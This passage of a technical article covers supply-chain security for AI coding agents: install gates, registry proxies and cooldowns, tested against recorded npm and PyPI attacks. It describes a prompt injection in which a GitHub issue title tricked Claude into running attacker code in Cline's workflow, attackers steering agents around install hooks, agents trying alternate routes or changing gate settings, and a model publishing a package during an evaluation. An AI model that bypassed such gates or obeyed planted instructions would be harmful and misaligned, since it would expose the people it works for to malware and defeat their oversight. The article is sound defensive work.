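The gate also does not need to know the motive, because an unapproved package is equally dangerous either way. But the motive does affect how strong the enforcement has to be. An agent that only wants to finish its task has no reason to avoid a hook that offers a working alternative. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, nearly always accepted the versions that YUL suggested. An attacker who knows about the hook, however, can write instructions that lead the agent around it. Bagmar and Saraf did not test their hook against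 such an attacker, and they call doing so the natural next experiment.

A company can't predict whether an agent that tries to get around the gate will be honest or steered by an attacker, so it should build the gate to stop an attacker and write the refusal messages for an honest agent. An agent that is refused once and then chooses an approved package needs no attention. If an agent tries several routes to the same package, or tries to change the gate's settings, somebody should stop it and read the files whose instructions it was following.

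### What a refusal should tell the agent

If a refusal doesn't name an approved alternative, the agent will look for its own and may try another route to the same package. When a developer refuses a command in Claude Code and adds a comment, the model receives the comment and continues working, much as it does with a hook's message. If the developer adds no comment, Claude Code normally stops.

Package managers differ in how well they explain a refusal. In Mansharof's examples, pnpm reports that the version is too new and gives its publication time and the cutoff. npm reports that it found no matching version from before the cutoff, then adds that in most cases the requested version doesn't exist. An agent that acts on this explanation may replace a good package or look for the version elsewhere.

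A proxy's explanation also has to pass through the installer, which may shorten or replace it. This is a good reason to keep a hook in front of the proxy, even though an agent can get around the hook. In most cases the agent will see the hook's explanation of the rule, and the proxy still enforces the rule when the agent bypasses the hook.

The refusal message should state which rule the request broke and name an approved package, as in the earlier `camelot-py` example. Bagmar and Saraf's hook returns the reasons for its decision and, for a vulnerable version, the lowest version that fixes the flaw. Any suggested package should come from the company's list, not from the refused package's description.

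### Overrides and exemptions

An exception for a legitimate package should add an entry to the gate's list and leave the gate on. Exempting a whole command from the sandbox also exempts everything the command might download or run.

A useful entry includes the package name, its exact version and source, the project that needs it, the person who approved it and the date the entry expires. The agent can draft the request, but it must not be able to write to the list.

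A developer who means to approve one installation in the harness can accidentally approve many later ones. If they approve a shell command in Claude Code and choose not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository, and that rule can cover a family of commands. A ban in the company's managed settings still overrides any rule saved this way.

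### Coverage and a test

The table shows what each gate covers when a team has configured it properly. "Network rules" means the registry proxy is the only permitted route to outside packages.

| How the code arrives | Command hook | Package-manager settings | Registry proxy alone | Proxy with network rules | Merge check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package named in an install command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it stays in the project |
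| Transitive dependency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the lockfile lists it |
| Another installer | Only if the hook recognises it | No | Only if it uses the proxy | Yes | If it changes the project |
| Git repository or web download | Only if the hook recognises it | Partly | No | Yes, unless the rules allow that host | If it changes the project |
| Code copied into the project | No | No | No | Only if it has to be downloaded | Yes, as ordinary code |
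| Installation with overridden settings | Only if the command shows it | No | Only if it still uses the proxy | Yes | If it changes the project |
| Cached file | If the command names the package | Depends on the tool | No | No | If the lockfile lists it |

A team can check its own coverage in an afternoon:

1. List every route by which outside code can reach the agent's machine or the project. Include the tools that the harness starts and the image from which the machine was built.
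2. Next to each route, write down the control, who can change it, and what happens if it stops working.
3. On a spare machine without passwords, choose a harmless package that the policy should refuse. Using the agent's account, request it by each route and check that the control refuses it and records the attempt.
4. Switch off the registry proxy and repeat the requests. No new package should install.
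5. Repeat the test whenever the harness, a package manager or the network rules change.

A completed list might look like this:

| Route | Control | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| All package installers | Registry proxy, with direct connections blocked | Security team |
| Git repositories and web downloads | List of permitted hosts, with approved copies inside the company | Security team |
| MCP servers, skills and plugins | Approved list with exact versions | Security team |
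| Container and machine images | Approved images, identified by hash | Operations team |
| Copied-in code | Review of every change | Repository owner |
| Cached packages | New machine for each task | Operations team |
| Commands exempt from the sandbox | None | Any developer |

The problem in the last row is the one to fix first. If developers can exempt commands from the sandbox, the team can move the network rules to a firewall outside the machine, where the exemption has no effect.

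## Which gates would have stopped recent attacks

Even a gate that no agent can bypass blocks only the packages its rules prohibit. To choose those rules, a company has to decide whether the greater danger is malicious packages under new names or malicious versions of genuine packages. The best evidence comes from the attacks of 2025 and 2026, many of which maintainers, registries and security researchers have described in detail.

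### axios

axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with over 100 million downloads a week. Solar Designer's *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how the attack began. Someone posing as a company's founder invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The "update" gave the attacker control of the computer and access to the maintainer's npm account.

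On 31 March 2026 the attacker published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 at 01:00. Kurmi (2026), in *axios Compromised on npm*, compared 1.14.1 with the previous release and found that only `package.json` had changed, with a new dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, that no axios code used. That package's install script fetched a remote-access program and contacted the attacker's server within two seconds of `npm install`.

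Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, found the attack with a package scanner and a tool that monitors network connections on build machines. The attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to delete the first public reports, so another axios maintainer contacted npm directly. npm removed both versions at 03:15 according to the maintainer's timeline, or at about 03:40 according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). Either way, 1.14.1 was online for about three hours. The security company Huntress saw at least 135 machines contact the attacker's server, and the total number of infections may have been higher.

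One victim was OpenAI, whose build workflow for signing macOS apps downloaded the malicious release. OpenAI blamed the workflow's use of a movable tag instead of a fixed commit, and the lack of a minimum release age. It found no sign that anyone had accessed user data but replaced its signing certificate. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, the company then sped up its rollout of release-age limits, but the TanStack attack in May still affected it.

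### LiteLLM and Telnyx

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the March attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, a library for telephone services, to a compromise of the security scanner Trivy that exposed API tokens. Attackers used a stolen token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes and blocked downloads after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then, users and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

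The Telnyx attack followed on 27 March. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes and blocked the malicious versions after 3 hours 42 minutes. Reports from trusted researchers triggered the block automatically. PyPI gives no download count for Telnyx.

PyPI says the malware ran on installation, but *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (Schneier, 2026) reports that LiteLLM 1.82.8 contained a `.pth` startup file that ran the malware the next time Python started. That could be only seconds after installation.

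The trigger also exposed the attack, because the malicious file started a second Python process, which ran the same file and started a third, until a machine at the research company FutureSearch crashed. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon then used Claude to confirm the malware in an isolated container and reported it to PyPI. Without the bug that caused the crash, the release might have stayed online longer.

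Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and also ran whenever Python started. The attackers apparently used GitHub tokens stolen from three LiteLLM engineers. They changed the release process with one account, approved the release with another and deleted the records with a third, so requiring a second person's approval didn't stop them.

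### Cline

Cline is itself a coding agent. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explains that its developers had let Claude run shell commands while sorting incoming GitHub issues. Anyone could therefore open an issue whose title tricked Claude into running their code. That code could plant files in a build cache that Cline's release workflow later used, giving the attacker access to the publishing tokens.

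A researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after receiving no response. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish `cline` 2.3.0, whose install script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI assistant. The release remained the latest version for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes a StepSecurity figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. Rizwan doesn't say how Cline noticed the release. No data was stolen, but the same script could have installed malware.

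### Shai-Hulud and later worms

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, runs from an install script, steals the victim's publishing tokens and uses them to add itself to the victim's packages. According to VentureBeat, it began with one maintainer who fell for a phishing message and spread to more than 500 packages. Each victim's infected releases appear and disappear separately, so there is no single figure for how long a worm stays online.

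Several later campaigns used the same method:

- The attack of 19 May 2026, with its 639 malicious versions, was part of the Shai-Hulud campaign, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.
- ChainDrop, the worm that began with keyv in August, started from a script that npm runs before installing a package. OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count of packages from the security company Aikido.
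- Later that month, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, all with valid attestations, as Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports.
- On 8 October, researchers detected a malicious release of Tensorlake's npm package about 11 minutes after publication. Tensorlake runs agents' code in isolation, but developers install this package outside the isolated environment.

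Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) warns that revoking a GitHub token stolen by the Tensorlake malware could, in some circumstances, trigger code that wipes the user's home folder. A team should therefore disconnect an infected machine before revoking its tokens.

In November, attackers used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to add a password stealer directly to projects rather than through a registry, and it ran in at least 1,806 repositories, according to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). In 771 cases they used an npm install script. A registry proxy doesn't inspect code that arrives in a commit, so the merge check also has to look for new install scripts in the project's own manifest.

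### New names with malware

In February 2026, Socket found 19 malicious npm packages with names such as `claud-code` and `suport-color`, in a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) also lists four harmless packages from the same attackers, perhaps meant for later use. The malware ran on import. Help Net Security notes that it stole some credentials at once but waited 48 to 96 hours before searching more deeply, except on build servers, where it didn't wait.

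*Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers behind MALFEX, a campaign researchers exposed in October 2026, had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. Not all malicious packages come from criminals. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published one on PyPI during a misconfigured evaluation.

### Which danger is greater

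According to PyPI, most malware there arrives in new packages, and 700 to 800 new projects, malicious or not, appear on the site every day.

Compromised releases reach far more machines. At its average rate, LiteLLM's malicious release gained as many downloads in 51 minutes as MALFEX did in about three years. Scanners and mirrors inflate both counts, but they can hardly explain such a large difference. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version instead of a pinned one.

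A typical team should therefore worry more about malicious versions of legitimate packages than about hallucinated package names. It installs the same popular packages every day, often on build servers that store passwords, and adds new packages much less often. No confirmed case of slopsquatting has so far spread as widely as the LiteLLM attack.

The axios attack combined both dangers, because the bad version of a well-known package brought in a new package that contained the malware. The requested package had a familiar name, so a gate would have needed to inspect the whole dependency tree to find the new one, which was less than a day old.

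### The attacks and the gates

The table applies each gate to the recorded requests, including transitive dependencies. It assumes that an agent requests the newest version, the cooldown is strict and list entries specify a source. The lockfile rule requires frozen installation when the task needs no new version. Otherwise, it requires the checks on lockfile changes before installation. In PromptMink, a coding agent's commit added a malicious npm package to a project. For `react-codeshift`, the table assumes that an attacker registered the name instead of Eriksen, at the same time.

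| Attack | Existence check | Approved names | Approved versions | 7-day cooldown | 90-day package age | Any attestation | Attestation from expected repository | Lockfile rule | Install scripts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| axios 1.14.1 | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Depends | Stopped |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Depends | Depends | Depends | Not stopped |
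| Telnyx | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Not stopped | Depends | Stopped | Stopped | Depends | Depends | Depends | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Depends | Depends | Depends | Stopped |
| ChainDrop, first release (keyv) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Depends | Stopped |
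| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Depends | Depends | Depends | Not stopped |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Depends | Depends | Depends | Stopped | Depends | Not stopped |
| MALFEX, oldest packages | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Depends | Stopped | Depends | Depends |
| `react-codeshift` | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Depends | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
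| PhantomRaven | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Depends | Depends | Depends | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| PromptMink | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Depends | Depends | Depends | Stopped | Depends | Depends |
| `torchtriton` | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Depends | Stopped | Depends | Stopped | Depends | Not stopped |

An existence check would have stopped none of these attacks, because every one used a package that existed. Allowing only approved versions would have stopped them all, provided nobody had approved the malicious version. A reviewer who approved LiteLLM 1.82.8 on the morning of its release would have let it in, so this gate depends on a delay before approval or a careful review.

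A list of approved package names and a strict cooldown would together have stopped all 13 attacks. The cooldown alone would have missed MALFEX's older packages, and the list alone would have let in both malicious LiteLLM releases.

### The contested cells

**Attestations and axios.** A gate that required a link to a GitHub workflow in the registry's record would have refused the malicious axios release, 1.14.1. Axios already used trusted publishing for its 1.x releases, but the record for 1.14.1 lacked the usual link. SecurityWeek quotes Huntress' explanation that the project had also kept a long-lived token, which npm used even when trusted publishing was available. Adventures in Nodeland argues that with trusted publishing the malicious release would have carried a valid signature, because the attacker was acting as the maintainer. This argument is stronger as a warning about the next attack,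 since the attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and might have been able to publish through the real workflow if the gate had made that necessary.

LiteLLM, Telnyx and Cline adopted trusted publishing only after they were attacked. A strict rule requiring attestations would have blocked their malicious releases, but also every earlier release. A company that used these packages would therefore have had to exempt them, and the exemption would probably have let the malware in. Only some of the Shai-Hulud packages had attestations, so the rule's effect would have varied by package.

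The October LiteLLM release came from the project's own pipeline, so it may well have passed a check that accepts any attestation. The build record for its container image listed the source as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen. If the PyPI package's attestation listed the same false repository, the stricter rule, which also checks the repository, would have rejected the release.

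Turning off install scripts would not have stopped LiteLLM version 1.82.8, even for users who accepted only wheels, because of its `.pth` file. Whether it would have stopped the Telnyx attack depends on whether the malicious code ran during a source build or later.

**Install scripts and npm.** The axios malware was in a package that axios never loaded, so blocking that package's install script would have prevented the infection, assuming the block worked. In January 2026, Koi Security disclosed six flaws in the JavaScript package managers npm, pnpm, Bun and vlt that allowed script blocking or lockfile checks to be bypassed under certain conditions. VentureBeat reports that the pnpm, Bun and vlt teams fixed theirs within weeks, while npm closed the report.

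A list of approved package names that included `cline` would have admitted version 2.3.0. That version's install script then requested `openclaw`, which a registry proxy would have refused unless someone had approved that package too. Whether the 90-day rule would have stopped the attack depends on how old `openclaw` was. The lockfile rule would not have helped, because developers usually install Cline for the whole machine, outside any project.

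**Lockfiles and compromised releases.** Most of these cells are marked "depends" because a frozen installation would have kept the earlier, safe version. If the agent was updating the package, the check would have detected only an ordinary new version for LiteLLM. For axios, it would have reported a new package with an install script and asked a person. `react-codeshift` runs through `npx` and never enters the lockfile.

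**Cooldowns.** A strict cooldown would have blocked the attacker's new `torchtriton` package, but it would also have blocked PyTorch's nightly builds. Anyone who exempted those builds might have exempted their dependencies too, including `torchtriton`. The results for Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop assume that npm removed their releases about as quickly as those in Santos-Grueiro's study. Whether a cooldown would have stopped SANDWORM_MODE, PhantomRaven and PromptMink depends on how old each package was when someone installed it.

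### Attackers would have adapted

This is all hindsight, and stricter gates would have led some attackers to act differently. The axios attacker published a harmless version of `plain-crypto-js` 18 hours before the malicious one, so that the package would have a history. If most companies had used a seven-day cooldown, the attacker could have prepared the package earlier and delayed the malware's activation.

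The cooldown results also depend on somebody else finding the malware. In the axios case, monitoring tools detected the malicious package, but at least some build machines had already run it. The LiteLLM malware was discovered after a bug in it crashed a victim's machine. The table therefore shows which rules would have stopped past attacks, and even a rule that stopped all of them could miss future ones.

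### One policy

A combined policy can use the list and the cooldown as its main rules and the others as support. Before installation, the registry proxy should apply this policy to every package in the dependency tree, including the coding agent's own updates and the tools the harness starts. If a task needs no new or updated package, the agent should use a frozen installation.

For each package, the gate first makes three checks:

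1. If the package doesn't come from the source the company has approved for that name, refuse it.
2. If somebody has confirmed malware in this exact file, refuse it.
3. If the name is on the approved list, treat the request as an update. Otherwise, treat it as a new name.

For a new name:

1. If the registry has no such package, refuse it and suggest an approved one.
2. If the package is less than 90 days old, refuse it unless a person grants an exception.
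3. Find the newest stable version that is at least seven days old. If there isn't one, refuse the package.
4. Scan that version. If the scanner flags the code, refuse it until a person has examined it.
5. Ask a person to approve the name, and show them its publisher, source repository, dependencies and any install script.
6. If they approve, record the package's source and the repository and workflow that normally build it.

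For an update:

1. Find the newest suitable version that is at least seven days old.
2. If its attestation is missing or different from the company's record, hold it. Packages that have never had attestations skip this step.
3. If the scanner flags it or it has a new install script, hold it.
4. Treat every new package it brings in as a new name.

The automatic refusals come first so that people review only the few requests that remain. Approved packages then install on a machine without valuable passwords, with their scripts off unless someone has allowed a particular script. Before the merge, a second check compares the lockfile with the approvals.

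PyPI recommends a shorter cooldown of three days, which would also have stopped the LiteLLM, Telnyx, axios and Cline attacks. Waiting the extra four days allows more time to find malware, but it means installing older software.

### Letting an urgent fix through

For urgent security fixes, PyPI gives a command that sets the wait to zero for one installation and names the exact version needed. But the zero applies to the whole command, so any dependencies it installs could also be only minutes old. The combined policy instead lifts the wait for one file, if all of these conditions hold:

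- The company uses a version with a published vulnerability, and someone other than the account that published the fix has confirmed it.
- The new version adds no dependency or install script, and a person has read the changes to its code.
- Its attestation matches the company's record, if the package normally has one.
- A member of the security team approves the exact version and hash for a named project.

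The approval expires after seven days, when the version passes the normal cooldown. If a fix needs a new dependency, the security team has to first examine that package as a new name.

These conditions would have caught several of the attacks even if someone had presented them as urgent fixes. axios 1.14.1 added a dependency, and the malicious releases of Cline and keyv added install scripts. LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have been harder to catch, because a reviewer who read only the main program could have missed the new `.pth` file.

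### An update to axios

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a project's dependencies at 01:30 UTC on 31 March 2026. The project uses an older, approved version of axios.

1. The agent requests the latest version, 1.14.1. The source is correct, nobody has yet added the release to a malware database, and axios is on the approved list, so the gate treats the request as an update.
2. Version 1.14.1 is 69 minutes old. The gate refuses it and offers the newest version from before 24 March.
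3. The agent could stop there. Suppose instead that it asks for an urgent exception because it believes the release fixes a vulnerability.
4. The gate finds no published vulnerability to justify the request. It also finds that 1.14.1 brings in `plain-crypto-js`, which is less than a day old and has an install script, and that the usual attestation is missing.
5. The gate refuses the exception and alerts the security team. The agent installs the older version and continues its work.

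Even if the team doesn't know at 01:30 that axios is compromised, the project needs no repair when npm removes the malicious release less than two hours later.

### A lookalike name in a setup file

Suppose a project needs `supports-color`, which is on the approved list, but a setup file contains an instruction for the agent to install `suport-color`, a misspelled package that is already 120 days old.

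1. The package comes from npm and no database lists it as malware, but its name isn't on the list. The gate treats it as a new name.
2. The package exists and is old enough to pass the 90-day rule. Its latest version also passes the cooldown.
3. The scanner finds nothing, because the malicious code is encrypted.
4. The gate asks a person to approve the package. The request shows an unknown publisher and a name two letters away from an approved package.
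5. The reviewer refuses it. The gate suggests `supports-color`, and the agent installs that and corrects the setup file.

If the reviewer approved the package out of habit, turning off install scripts would not help, because this malware runs on import. The malware would find no valuable passwords on the agent's machine. On an ordinary machine, its second stage would not start for at least 48 hours, so it would never run there if the company deletes the machine after the task. The malware could still reach production, because the merge check would find the package's name on the approved list.
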